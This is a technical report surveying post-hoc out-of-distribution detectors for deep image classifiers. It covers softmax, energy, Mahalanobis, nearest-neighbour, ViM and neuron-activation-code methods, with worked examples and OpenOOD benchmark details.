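# Detecting unfamiliar inputs from neuron activations in deep classifiers

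## What the detection problem is and how detectors are measured

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising inputs that do not come from the distribution that produced a machine-learning model's training data, so that a system can set them aside instead of acting on the model's answer. An image classifier has a fixed list of classes and assigns one of them to every image, even when the image shows something not on the list. A diagnostic model will label a disease absent from its training data as one it was trained on, and driving software will assign a known class to an unfamiliar object. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2024), a survey of the field, gives both cases as reasons for wanting a detector. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) credits the name of the problem to Hendrycks and Gimpel's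 *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). Hendrycks and Gimpel's paper also set the pattern for testing detectors, which is to treat images from one dataset as familiar and images from another as unfamiliar, then measure how well a score separates them.

Some detectors look for signs of unfamiliarity in the activations of the classifier's neurons. Following one image through the network shows what information these detectors can use.

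### From image to probabilities

A deep classifier is a stack of layers. Each layer holds many neurons, and each neuron turns numbers from the layer below into one number of its own, its activation. Many networks pass that number through a ReLU, a function that replaces negative values with zero. The activations that enter the final layer form a vector a, the penultimate features. The final layer is linear: it multiplies a by a weight matrix W and adds a vector b, so that z = Wa + b. The result holds one raw score, or logit, per class. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities,

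p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j),

and the class with the largest probability is the prediction.

These probabilities always sum to one over the known classes, with no share reserved for "none of these". They also depend only on the gaps between logits. For example, a made-up cat-dog classifier has two penultimate-layer features, a₁ for pointed ears and a₂ for a long snout, and its logits are 2a₁ − a₂ for cat and 2a₂ − a₁ for dog. A photograph of a cat gives a = (2, 0.5), so the logits are 3.5 and −1, the gap is 4.5, and the probability of cat is 98.9%. If the tail fins of an airplane activate the ear feature and give a = (1.8, 0.3), the logits are 3.3 and −1.2. The gap is again 4.5, so the classifier also assigns the airplane a 98.9% probability of being a cat.

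Nothing in the training discourages this outcome. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that training doesn't push a classifier to learn any features beyond those that separate its own classes. They trained a ResNet-18, an 18-layer convolutional network, on airplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs. The dogs' features largely overlapped with the cats'. A detector based on Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far an input's features lie from those of the training classes, distinguished the dogs from the known classes barely better than chance. This problem is more serious than overconfidence, because if the features of two groups coincide, no score computed from those features can separate them.

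### What counts as out-of-distribution

In-distribution (ID) inputs come from the same distribution and the same classes as the training data, and out-of-distribution (OOD) inputs do not. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023), the paper behind the benchmark described below, defines this formally for distributions over pairs of an image and its label. A distribution is OOD relative to the ID one if, for every δ between 0 and 1, some region holds more than a share δ of the OOD distribution and less than any positive share ε of the ID distribution. In other words, practically all of the OOD data lie where the ID data have no mass. A picture of a car is OOD for a dataset of animals because the label "car" has probability zero there. The definition depends largely on the label, which a detector never receives. The dogs in Li and colleagues' experiment are OOD by this definition, however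 close their features are to those of cats.

Test data can contain classes that were absent from training (semantic shift). It can also contain the training classes in a different style, lighting or image quality (covariate shift). *COOkeD* (2025), a paper on combining several detectors, counts only semantic shift as OOD, arguing that the classifier should handle a known class in an unfamiliar style. Zhang and colleagues agree, since a blurry dog is still a dog. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Feature Construction in Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) disagrees, arguing that a change of style or quality can make the network's output unreliable and that detectors should catch it. Which view is right seems to depend on how well the classifier in question handles such changes. The standard benchmarks test for new classes, and this report uses "OOD" in that sense from here on, except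 for "full-spectrum" tests, which add restyled and corrupted images to the ID data.

Near-OOD inputs come from new classes that resemble the training classes, and far-OOD inputs come from new classes that clearly do not. For a classifier of animals and vehicles, a photograph of a bottle is near-OOD and a handwritten digit is far-OOD. According to *COOkeD*, near-OOD images are harder to detect because they differ from the training images only in class, while far-OOD images also differ in style or low-level statistics, which a detector can use.

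OOD detection is closely related to misclassification detection, which looks for wrong answers on ID inputs, and to open-set recognition, which also looks for unknown classes. Researchers disagree about how open-set recognition relates to OOD detection. Lu and colleagues limit open-set recognition to new classes within the same domain, while Zhang and colleagues argue that the two fields pursue the same goal under different names and are held back by testing their methods separately.

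Lu and colleagues sort OOD detectors by how much access they need. Training-driven methods change how the classifier learns. Post-hoc detectors use a trained classifier without changing its weights. Test-time methods also start from a trained classifier but adapt to inputs during use. The neuron-based detectors considered here are post-hoc, which makes them easy to try on a model already in service. Guglielmo and Masana (2026) stress this advantage in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*.

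### Scores, thresholds, AUROC and FPR95

A detector computes a scalar score S(x) for each input x, accepts x as ID if S(x) is at least a threshold τ, and flags it as OOD otherwise. Some papers use the opposite sign, but here a higher score always means x is more ID-like. The simplest score is the largest softmax probability, which Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed as a baseline.

Accuracy is a poor measure of such a detector. If one input in a hundred is OOD, a detector that accepts everything is 99% accurate but catches none of the OOD inputs. Researchers therefore report two other numbers, and ten example scores are enough to compute both.

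| Group | Scores |
|---|---|
| Five ID images | 9, 8, 7, 6, 3 |
| Five OOD images | 5, 4, 2, 1, 0 |

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the share of accepted ID images against the share of accepted OOD images as the threshold changes. This area equals the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image, so we can compute it by counting pairs. The five ID and five OOD images form 25 pairs. The ID scores 9, 8, 7 and 6 exceed all five OOD scores, which gives 20 pairs, and the ID score 3 exceeds the OOD scores 2, 1 and 0, which gives 3 more. The AUROC is therefore 23/25, or 92%. A tie would count as half a pair. Random scoring would give an AUROC of 50% on average.

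FPR95 is the share of OOD images that the detector accepts when the threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. With only five ID images, accepting at least 95% means accepting all five, so τ must drop to 3. The detector then also accepts the OOD images with scores 5 and 4, so the FPR95 is 2/5, or 40%.

Hendrycks and Gimpel offer a rough scale, which they call debatable, on which an AUROC above 90% is excellent. The example detector meets that standard but still accepts two in five unfamiliar images. This is because one ID image has an unusually low score. Raising that score from 3 to 5.5 would bring the AUROC to 100% and the FPR95 to zero. Real test sets are less sensitive to a single image, since with 9,000 ID images the threshold may reject the 450 with the lowest scores. Still, FPR95 depends heavily on the lower tail of the ID scores, while AUROC reflects the whole ordering.

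Not all papers define FPR95 the same way. Liu, Tian and colleagues (2023), in *Neuron Activation Coverage*, define it as above, and so do Li and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as the "positive" class, so their version, read literally, is the share of ID images that the detector rejects when it catches 95% of OOD images. On the toy scores, this requires a threshold just above 5, which rejects one ID image in five, so the same detector gets 20% instead of 40%. Comparing FPR95 across papers therefore requires checking which definition each one uses. AUROC is the same whichever class is positive, because swapping the two groups and reversing the sign of every score leaves every pairwise comparison unchanged.

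Neither metric depends on how common OOD inputs are. This is convenient for benchmarks but less useful for anyone running a system, where the share of false alarms does depend on it. Suppose a detector has an FPR95 of 40% and meets 10,000 inputs, of which 100 are OOD. It flags 60 of the OOD inputs and 5% of the 9,900 ID inputs, or 495, so only about one in nine flagged inputs is OOD.

A score can be useful for detection even if it is a poor estimate of probability. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits, the average probability of its predicted class was 91%, which is far too high for inputs that contain no digit. But real digits tended to get even higher values, so the same score separated noise from digits with an AUROC of 90%.

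### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

Before shared benchmarks, authors chose their own test sets. Zhang and colleagues reviewed more than a hundred recent papers and found no consistent choice of OOD data. Some authors had tuned their detectors on the same OOD images they later tested on, and some popular test sets contained resizing artefacts that revealed which images were OOD. The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark standardizes the ID sets, classifiers, OOD sets and tuning data.

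| ID set | Standard network | ID accuracy | Near-OOD test sets | Far-OOD test sets | Validation outliers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 | 95.06% | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 held-out classes |
| CIFAR-100 | ResNet-18 | 77.25% | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 | the same 1,000 images |
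| ImageNet-200 | ResNet-18 | 86.37% | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | 1,763 held-out OpenImage-O images |
| ImageNet-1K | ResNet-50 | 76.18% | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O | the same 1,763 images |

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are sets of small colour images with ten and a hundred classes. Both come from the same larger collection, so their images differ very little in style, and each serves as a near-OOD set for the other. Tiny ImageNet, another near-OOD set, contains small pictures of other objects. The far-OOD sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN (house numbers), Textures (surface patterns) and Places365 (scenes). Zhang and colleagues removed 1,203 images from Tiny ImageNet and 1,305 from Places365 because their content overlapped with the CIFAR classes.

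ImageNet-1K is much larger, with 1,000 classes and 1.2 million training images. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset that takes less computing power to use. SSB-hard has 49,000 images in 980 categories from the wider ImageNet-21K collection, and NINCO is a hand-curated set of 5,879 images. iNaturalist contains photographs of living species, and OpenImage-O comes from the general-purpose Open Images collection.

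The "near" and "far" groups in the table are based on image content for CIFAR. ImageNet's thousand classes are so varied that Zhang and colleagues could not group its OOD sets this way, so they used how hard each set was for existing detectors. Near-OOD is therefore harder than far-OOD on ImageNet partly by definition. When the sets are grouped by content, the far ones are not always easier. On CIFAR-100, the softmax baseline reaches an AUROC of 80.27% on the near sets and only 77.76% on the far ones.

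For CIFAR and ImageNet-200, Zhang and colleagues trained each classifier three times and reported the mean and spread of the results. For ImageNet-1K, they used a public pre-trained ResNet-50 and also ran post-hoc detectors on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. The main near-OOD and far-OOD figures are averages over the datasets in each group, so NINCO, with a few thousand images, counts as much as SSB-hard, with 49,000.

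Many detectors have settings, such as the percentage of activations to remove. OpenOOD chooses them by trying a range of values and keeping the one with the best AUROC on a small set of ID and OOD validation images. The validation outliers share no classes with the test sets, which prevents the leak in earlier work. However, they come from Tiny ImageNet and OpenImage-O, which also supply test images, and this may help detectors that need tuning.

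### Two uses of neurons

The step from features to logits loses information. A ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 reduces 512 penultimate features to ten logits, and many different activation patterns produce nearly the same logits. Earlier layers hold even more information. Researchers have tried to use this information by measuring or editing the activations.

The detector checks whether an image puts neurons into states that training images commonly produce. It first passes the training images through the network and records how the neurons behave, either as on or off or in finer gradations. A new image gets a low score if it puts many neurons into states that were rare or absent in the record. Liu and colleagues took the idea from software testing, where untested code is a likely place for bugs. By analogy, they expect the network to misclassify images when neurons enter a state that the training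 data hardly covered.

An editing detector clips very large penultimate activations, sets small ones to zero or multiplies the whole vector by a factor. It then sends the altered features through the final layer and computes an ordinary logit score, such as the energy score, which condenses all the logits into one number. Clipping is based on the observation that OOD images often trigger abnormally high activations, which produce overconfident predictions. Liu and colleagues object that clipping lowers the classifier's accuracy on ID images. They concede that one can keep the original features for the prediction and use the edited copy only for the score, which adds little computation as long as the edits affect only the late layers.

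## Scores from logits and from distances between features

The baselines for detectors that record neuron states are the logit scores that activation-shaping detectors use and several scores based on distances between feature vectors. All of these scores start from the penultimate features a and the logits z = Wa + b, but they differ in how much of a they use and in what they require from the training data.

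### Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

Hendrycks and Gimpel's baseline, the maximum softmax probability, is

S_MSP = max_k p_k = 1 / Σ_j exp(z_j − z_max),

where z_max is the largest logit. It needs nothing except the trained classifier. Since it ignores the level of the logits, (8, 1, 1) and (3, −4, −4), which both have gaps of 7, get the same score, 1/(1 + 2e⁻⁷), or about 0.998.

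The simplest way to keep the level of the logits is to use the largest one directly, S_max = z_max. Wang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *ViM*, a paper on combining logits with features, credit this maximum-logit score to later work by Hendrycks and others, who tried it on ImageNet. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, use all the logits instead. They define an energy that is low for familiar inputs, and its negative is the energy score:

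S_energy = log Σ_k exp(z_k).

Their general formula also has a temperature, which is set to 1 here. Like the softmax baseline, both scores need no training data.

| Logits | Maximum softmax probability | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (8, 1, 1) | 0.998 | 8 | 8.0 |
| (3, −4, −4) | 0.998 | 3 | 3.0 |
| (8, 8, 1) | 0.500 | 8 | 8.7 |

With K classes, the energy score lies between z_max and z_max + log K, and it stays close to the maximum logit whenever one logit dominates. In the last row, two classes tie, which halves the softmax probability, leaves the maximum logit unchanged and raises the energy score by log 2. An input on the border between two classes can therefore get a higher energy score than a clear member of either.

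The three scores satisfy log S_MSP = S_max − S_energy. Liu, Wang and colleagues use this identity to explain why softmax confidence is a weak detector. Both terms on the right tend to be higher for ID inputs, so the subtraction cancels much of the useful signal. In one of their examples, a CIFAR-10 image and a house number have softmax probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energy scores of 11.19 and 7.11. The gap in energy scores can be much smaller, as with the cat and the airplane from the earlier two-feature example, which have equal softmax probabilities and energy scores of 3.51 and 3.31.

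Liu, Wang and colleagues also claim that energy is aligned with the probability density of the inputs. They argue that the training loss, log Σ_k exp(z_k) − z_y for correct class y, pushes the score up on training data. But the loss doesn't fix the overall level of the logits. Adding any number c(x) to all the logits of an input x raises the energy score by c(x) without changing the loss or the prediction. Training can still raise the score indirectly. A gradient step on the logits raises the correct one while keeping their mean constant, so the largest logit rises as the gaps widen. Training is therefore likely to produce high energy scores on training data, but this doesn't make the score an estimate of density.

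None of the three scores can detect a change v in the features that satisfies Wv = 0, because it leaves every logit the same. Suppose the cat-dog classifier had a third feature, for metal surfaces, to which the final layer gave zero weight. The features (2, 0.5, 0) and (2, 0.5, 6) would then produce identical logits, and no logit score could separate a cat from a metallic object with cat-like ears. Such changes form the null space of W. Wang and colleagues cite an experiment that used them to produce images that were unlike anything in the training set but that the classifier still labelled with high confidence.

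How much information the final layer discards depends on how many features it takes in and how many logits it produces. The CIFAR-10 ResNet-18 has 512 features and ten logits, so the layer's null space has at least 502 dimensions. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) examines SwinV2-B, a vision transformer, on ImageNet. That network maps 1,024 features to 1,000 logits, so its null space is guaranteed only 24 dimensions. For such a network, most of the information loss comes from reducing the 1,000 logits to one number.

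Even if the final layer discarded nothing, an image from a new class that resembles a training class could produce logits as high as those of a real member. Yang, Kim and Bahk (2026) regard this as the basic weakness of logit scores, and in *CORE* they score confidence and leftover feature directions separately.

### Mahalanobis distance

Distance scores compare the whole vector a with the training features. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fit a Gaussian distribution to each class. One pass over the labelled training images gives a mean feature vector μ_c for each class c and one covariance matrix shared by all classes,

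V = (1/N) Σ_i (a_i − μ_{y_i})(a_i − μ_{y_i})ᵀ,

where a_i and y_i are the features and label of training image i. The score is the negative squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean:

S_Maha = −min_c (a − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (a − μ_c).

The inverse covariance scales each offset relative to the typical spread in its direction. Suppose V = diag(4, 0.25), so the standard deviations are 2 and 0.5. The offsets (2, 0) and (0, 2) have the same ordinary length, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are 4/4 = 1 and 4/0.25 = 16, because the first is one standard deviation from the mean and the second is four.

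Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian model by its link to the softmax classifier. If each class is Gaussian with the same covariance V, the log density of class c is −½aᵀV⁻¹a, plus a term linear in a, plus a constant. The quadratic term is the same for every class, so it cancels in the class probabilities, which then have exactly the form of a linear layer followed by softmax.

The converse doesn't hold, because features that are far from Gaussian can also feed an accurate linear layer. Lee and colleagues claim only that trained features "might" follow such a distribution. In support, they used a 34-layer ResNet to assign each test image to the class with the nearest mean, and matched the accuracy of the softmax layer. This shows that the distances rank the classes correctly for ID images, but not that the size of the smallest distance identifies unfamiliar images.

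The quadratic term that cancels in the softmax stays in the Mahalanobis distance, so the distance can detect changes that the logits don't reflect. If the metal feature stays near zero in all the cat and dog photographs, its variance is tiny, and a value of 6 puts the input very far from both classes. However, the score depends on how well a finite training set determines V, which has about 2.1 million distinct entries for the 2,048 features of a ResNet-50.

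The full detector of Lee and colleagues also slightly changes the pixels of each input to raise its score before measuring the distance. It then takes a weighted sum of scores from several layers, with weights fitted by logistic regression on validation samples. According to Müller and Hein, later researchers mostly used only the features from the penultimate layer, so "Mahalanobis" in a results table may refer to a simpler method than the original.

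### Why Mahalanobis distance fails on some networks

Mahalanobis distance works very well on some networks and poorly on others that classify equally well. Researchers have proposed several explanations, and each suggests a different fix.

One explanation concerns the inverse of V. Along the eigenvectors of V, the squared distance from a class mean becomes a sum,

Σ_d l_d² / λ_d,

where l_d is the offset along the dth eigenvector and λ_d is the variance of the training features in that direction. When some λ_d are tiny, small errors in estimating them have large effects. If λ_d is 0.0001, an offset of 0.02 contributes 4 to the distance, but if the estimate comes out at half the true value, it contributes 8. A covariance matrix whose largest and smallest eigenvalues differ by many orders of magnitude is poorly conditioned, and computing its inverse can be numerically unstable. Sun, Ming and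 colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, list this among their reasons for avoiding it.

Even with a perfectly estimated V, the Mahalanobis distance can fail to separate OOD inputs from ID data. *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection* (Ren, Fort and colleagues, 2021) simulated data with 1,024 features. Only the first feature distinguished the classes, which had means of −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.25. The OOD groups were centred at −3 and 3 on that feature, eight standard deviations from the nearest class, and matched the ID data in all the others. The distance detected them with an AUROC of only 83.13%.

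This happens because a shift of eight standard deviations adds 64 to the squared distance, while random variation across the 1,024 features gives the total for ID inputs a standard deviation of about 45. The two groups therefore overlap heavily. Ren and colleagues found a similar pattern in a real network trained on CIFAR-100. CIFAR-10 images stood out along the 120 directions with the largest eigenvalues, while the remaining directions contributed much of the total distance but almost no separation.

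Their repair is relative Mahalanobis distance. It fits one more Gaussian to all the training features without regard to class, with mean μ₀ and covariance V₀, and subtracts the distance to it:

S_rel = −min_c [(a − μ_c)ᵀ V⁻¹ (a − μ_c) − (a − μ₀)ᵀ V₀⁻¹ (a − μ₀)].

Up to a scaling and a constant, this score is the logarithm of how many times more likely the features are under the best class than under the training data as a whole. In directions where all classes look alike, the two distances nearly cancel. With this score, the simulated groups separate perfectly, and the AUROC on the real network rose from 74.98% to 81.08%. Ren and colleagues could improve detection nearly as much by keeping only the leading eigenvectors of V, but they had to choose how many to keep.

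The subtraction also discards information. V₀ equals V plus the covariance of the class means, which has rank at most K − 1 for K classes, so relative Mahalanobis distance depends on at most K − 1 linear combinations of the features. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, that is nine combinations of 512 features. An input can be extremely unusual in the other directions without changing its score, although plain Mahalanobis distance would flag it. Relative Mahalanobis distance therefore suits near-OOD inputs, for which Ren and colleagues designed it, better than inputs that are unusual in ways unrelated to the classes. It also helped less after fine-tuning. On a vision transformer fine-tuned on CIFAR, plain Mahalanobis distance did slightly better than the relative version, perhaps because fine-tuning had removed many of the uninformative features.

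The Gaussian assumption may also be wrong. Sun and colleagues tested the features of each class for normality, and the test rejected it at the 5% level. With a large sample, however, such a test rejects normality even when the features are close to Gaussian, so the result alone doesn't explain why detection fails.

Müller and Hein find more specific evidence in feature norms, the lengths of the vectors a. In high dimensions, samples from a Gaussian have norms tightly concentrated around √(tr V + ‖μ‖²). They compared samples from the Gaussians fitted to SwinV2-B with the network's real training features, whose norms varied far more, both within and between classes. They also measured how much the variances of individual classes deviate from the shared covariance. The deviation was 0.26 for SwinV2-B, but only 0.05 for a ViT-B/16 on which Mahalanobis distance works well, trained with a particular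 mix of augmentation and regularisation ("augreg").

A one-dimensional example shows how a shared covariance fails when classes differ in spread. Suppose classes A and B have the same number of images, A with mean 10 and standard deviation 2, and B with mean 2 and standard deviation 0.4. The shared variance is (4 + 0.16)/2 = 2.08. An OOD input at 3.2 is three standard deviations from B's mean, but its squared distance is only 1.2²/2.08, or 0.7. A genuine member of A at 14, two standard deviations from its class mean, has a squared distance of 4²/2.08, or 7.7. Any threshold that rejects the OOD input would also reject the genuine member of A.

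With SwinV2-B, inputs with small feature norms also looked familiar and those with large norms looked unfamiliar, whether they were ID or OOD. Detection improved when Müller and Hein enlarged the feature norms of OOD images and got worse when they shrank them. This test is stronger evidence than a correlation because it changes the norm without changing the direction. The effect of the norm also explains why Mahalanobis detectors fail on black or single-colour images, which often trigger only weak activations and so have features with small norms.

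Müller and Hein's repair is to divide every feature vector by its length,

u = a / ‖a‖,

then estimate the class means and shared covariance from the normalised training features and compute S_Maha as before. They call the method Mahalanobis++, and other papers use the name MDS++. It needs the same labelled training data as the original and adds no settings to tune. Normalised features lie on a sphere, so they can't be exactly Gaussian either, but they fit the model better. For SwinV2-B, the deviation between class variances fell from 0.26 to 0.12. The false alarms also spread more evenly: at a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, the rejected ones came from 728 of the 1,000 classes, up from 634.

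Normalisation failed to help on three of the 44 ImageNet networks that Müller and Hein tested: a ResNet-50 and two augreg transformers. The transformers' feature norms already behaved as a Gaussian model predicts, which fits Müller and Hein's explanation. Because MDS++ normalises feature vectors, it gives a and 3a the same score, so it cannot detect an OOD input whose feature vector has an ordinary direction but an abnormal length.

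Yang and colleagues instead attribute the failures of Mahalanobis distance to a collapse of the covariance in high dimensions, and describe normalisation as improving its conditioning. Müller and Hein's scaling experiment supports the role of norms more directly. Both problems could affect the same network, and normalising the features changes both the covariance and the norms.

### Nearest-neighbour distance

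Sun and colleagues avoid fitting any distribution. They store the normalised features of the training images, find the kth closest one to the normalised features u of a new input, and use the negative distance as the score:

S_kNN = −‖u − u_(k)‖.

The method needs the stored features, but not labels, means or a covariance. For 1.2 million ImageNet images with 2,048 features each, they take up about 10 gigabytes in 32-bit precision. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, a random 1% sample worked about as well, provided k shrank in proportion, from 1,000 to 10. The best k depends on the dataset, and they used validation to choose 50 for CIFAR-10 and 200 for CIFAR-100.

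Normalisation matters even more here than for Mahalanobis distance. Without it, FPR95 on ImageNet was 61 percentage points higher. Suppose the features of an ID input and its neighbour both have norm 10 and are 60° apart, so the distance between them is 10. An OOD feature with norm 2 that is 80° from a training feature of norm 10 is only 9.85 away from it. The OOD input is therefore closer, even though its direction is less familiar. After normalisation, the distances are 1.00 for the ID input and 1.29 for the OOD input, so the ID input is closer.

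Sun and colleagues attribute the effect to ID features having larger norms than OOD features. Müller and Hein find that this isn't true of networks in general. There is still reason to normalise, since any large variation in norm can distort the distances.

Sun and colleagues also prove that thresholding this distance matches the best possible decision based on an estimated density, because a close kth neighbour means that the density of training features near the input is high. But the proof assumes that OOD inputs are spread evenly over the region where ID data are rare, and that none occur where ID data are common. Near-OOD inputs can violate this assumption, as the dogs with cat-like features did in Li and colleagues' experiment.

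Another difficulty in high dimensions, emphasised by Yang and colleagues, is hubness, where a few stored vectors can become the nearest neighbours of a disproportionate number of other points. An OOD input near one of these hubs appears closer to the training data than it should. Yang and colleagues report that nearest-neighbour distances separate OOD inputs from familiar ones on a ResNet-18 but bunch together on a ViT-B/16. Sun and colleagues, however, had found that nearest-neighbour distance worked clearly better than Mahalanobis distance on a ViT-B/16. Different training may explain the disagreement, since Müller and Hein show that transformers with the same architecture can have very different feature norms.

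### ViM

ViM (virtual-logit matching), by Wang and colleagues, combines the class information in the logits with the feature information that the final layer discards. It first moves the origin of feature space to −W⁺b, where W⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of W, so that the logits at the new origin are as close to zero as possible. It then computes the top D eigenvectors of XᵀX, where each row of X is the shifted feature vector of one training image. These eigenvectors are the directions that account for most of the training features' total squared length, and they span the principal subspace. The residual r is the part of a new feature vector that is orthogonal to this subspace.

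ViM turns the length of r into an extra logit, α‖r‖, for an imaginary "unknown" class. The constant α is the average maximum logit over a sample of training images divided by their average residual length, which puts the extra logit on the same scale as the real ones. The softmax probability of the unknown class then measures how unfamiliar the input is. Taking the log-odds of that probability and reversing the sign gives an equivalent score in which higher means more ID-like:

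S_ViM = log Σ_k exp(z_k) − α‖r‖.

The ViM score is the energy score minus a penalty for the residual, the part of the feature vector outside the principal subspace. The penalty is the residual's length times α, which is the average maximum logit divided by the average residual length on training images. If those averages are 10 and 5, then α = 2. An input with an energy score of 9 and a residual of length 3 gets 9 − 2 × 3 = 3. Another with the same energy score and a residual of length 7 gets 9 − 2 × 7 = −5, so ViM separates two inputs that the energy score alone can't.

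ViM needs training features to find the subspace and α, but it doesn't need their labels, as Guglielmo and Masana note in their comparison of detectors. The user must also choose D. ViM measures the plain length of the residual, so it never divides by the tiny eigenvalues that make Mahalanobis distance unstable. But it treats all directions outside the subspace alike, even if training features vary much more in some than in others.

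Wang and colleagues include the logits because the residual alone doesn't show which class an input resembles. They think this is why residual scores did worse on iNaturalist, where telling new species from known classes depends on fine detail. Yang and colleagues object that ViM still uses only the residual's length, although the residual's direction differs from class to class. Because ViM adds the two parts, one can also offset the other. In the example above, an input with the large residual of 7 but an energy score of 19 gets 19 − 14 = 5, which is higher than the score of the input with the small residual.

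## Coverage by on-off activation codes

The energy score, Mahalanobis distance and ViM all depend on the sizes of the activations. A simpler approach records only which neurons are active. Researchers first used these records to test neural networks before deployment and later to detect OOD inputs.

### Neuron coverage in software testing

Programmers judge how thorough their tests are by code coverage, the share of a program's statements that the tests execute. This measure is of little use for a neural network, because almost every input runs the same code and the learned weights determine the network's behaviour. In *DeepXplore*, Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) found that in most of the systems they tested, a single random input executed all of the code but activated less than 10% of the neurons.

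They therefore counted neurons instead. If N is the set of neurons and a_n(x) is the output of neuron n on input x, the neuron coverage of a test set T at threshold t is

NC(T, t) = |{n ∈ N : a_n(x) > t for at least one x ∈ T}| / |N|.

Pei and colleagues use an example to explain why untested states might hide errors. They describe a network that distinguishes faces from cars and has one neuron for noses and another for the colour red. Few random test photographs contain a red nose, so testing could easily miss that the network labels a clown as a car. Neuron coverage alone wouldn't reveal this gap, because a photograph of an ordinary nose and one of a red car would cover both neurons without testing the combination.

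*DeepGauge* (Ma, Juefei-Xu and colleagues, 2018) defines coverage relative to each neuron's outputs on the training set. It divides the range between a neuron's lowest and highest training outputs into k equal sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. A separate measure, strong neuron activation coverage, is the share of neurons that at least one test pushes above their training maximum. If a neuron's training outputs range from 0 to 10 and k = 5, tests with outputs of 1, 3 and 12 reach two of the five sections and the region above the range. Ma and colleagues regard outputs outside the range as corner cases, where errors can go unnoticed because ordinary test images rarely produce such outputs.

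To test this, they added adversarial images, which an attacker alters slightly to cause misclassification, to the 10,000 MNIST test images. On LeNet-4, a small network with 148 neurons, one attack raised strong neuron activation coverage from 13.5% to 27.7%, but another left it at 13.5%. Errors therefore don't always come with activations above the training range. Some of the increase may come from doubling the number of test images, since adding images cannot lower coverage.

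### Objections to coverage as a testing goal

Neuron coverage is easy to saturate. *Towards Improved Testing For Deep Learning* (2019) cites experiments in which 25 random inputs brought it close to 100%, and reports that undiscovered errors remained after that point. *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading* (2019) argues that coverage-guided tools probably found faults by searching for adversarial images rather than by reaching high coverage.

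*Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?* (Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested whether higher neuron coverage goes with more successful adversarial attacks. The researchers modified two attacks to activate more neurons and generated 2,095 test sets for eight networks. Only 2 of 64 results showed a strong positive correlation between coverage and attack success, and 33 showed a negative one. Higher coverage also tended to make the images less natural. The researchers warn against making coverage the goal of test generation, though they don't call it useless.

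Defenders of coverage have tried to improve the measure. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing* (2021) proposes a measure based on the density of neuron outputs, so that common and rare values both count. A critical review, *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026), objects that this measure can change with the order of the tests and has no known upper bound that testers could use to decide when to stop. There is also some evidence that coverage-driven tests find different errors than gradient-based attacks do. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) reports that retraining on images from such attacks doesn't repair the errors that coverage-driven tests expose.

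Most of these objections don't apply to OOD detection. A detector only needs OOD images to put neurons into states that training images rarely produce, whether or not high coverage exposes bugs. The saturation result does matter, though. If 25 images can activate nearly every neuron, a full training set will leave almost none unused, so a detector that flags only first-time activations will rarely flag anything. It needs to use either combinations of neurons or a more detailed record of each one.

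### From coverage to Hamming distance

Cheng, Nührenberg and Yasuoka (2018), in *Runtime Monitoring Neuron Activation Patterns*, use combinations. They choose a ReLU layer and turn its activations into a code h(x), with

h_i(x) = 1 if a_i(x) > 0, and 0 otherwise.

After training, they pass the training images through the network again. For each class c, they store the set Z_c of codes from the images of that class that the network classifies correctly. When a new image arrives, the network predicts a class ŷ, and the detector looks for the stored code of that class with the smallest Hamming distance H, the number of positions in which two codes differ. The score is the negative of this distance:

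S_code(x) = −min_{u ∈ Z_ŷ} H(h(x), u).

The detector flags the image if the distance exceeds a limit γ. Suppose the layer has six neurons and the predicted class has two stored codes, 110100 and 110110.

| Test code | Distance to 110100 | Distance to 110110 | Smallest distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 110101 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 001011 | 6 | 5 | 5 |

With the limit γ = 1, the detector accepts 110101 and flags 001011. With γ = 0, it flags both. Of the 64 possible codes, the detector accepts 2 with γ = 0, 12 with γ = 1 and 32 with γ = 2.

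Cheng and colleagues store each class's codes in a binary decision diagram, a graph that checks one bit at a time and merges branches that lead to the same answer. A lookup takes at most one step per neuron, however many codes the diagram contains. It is also easy to add all codes within distance 1 of a stored code by freeing each bit in turn. For example, 001 gives −01, 0−1 and 00−, where the dash stands for either value. However, the diagram can become very large, and they put the practical limit at around 200 neurons.

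They monitor the last hidden layer because, they reason, neurons near the output represent high-level features. This layer has 40 neurons in their MNIST network and 84 in their German traffic sign (GTSRB) network. For traffic signs, they built a monitor only for the stop sign and used only the quarter of the neurons with the largest gradients |∂z_c/∂a_i| of the stop-sign logit. In the last hidden layer, this gradient is the size of the weight, |W_ci|.

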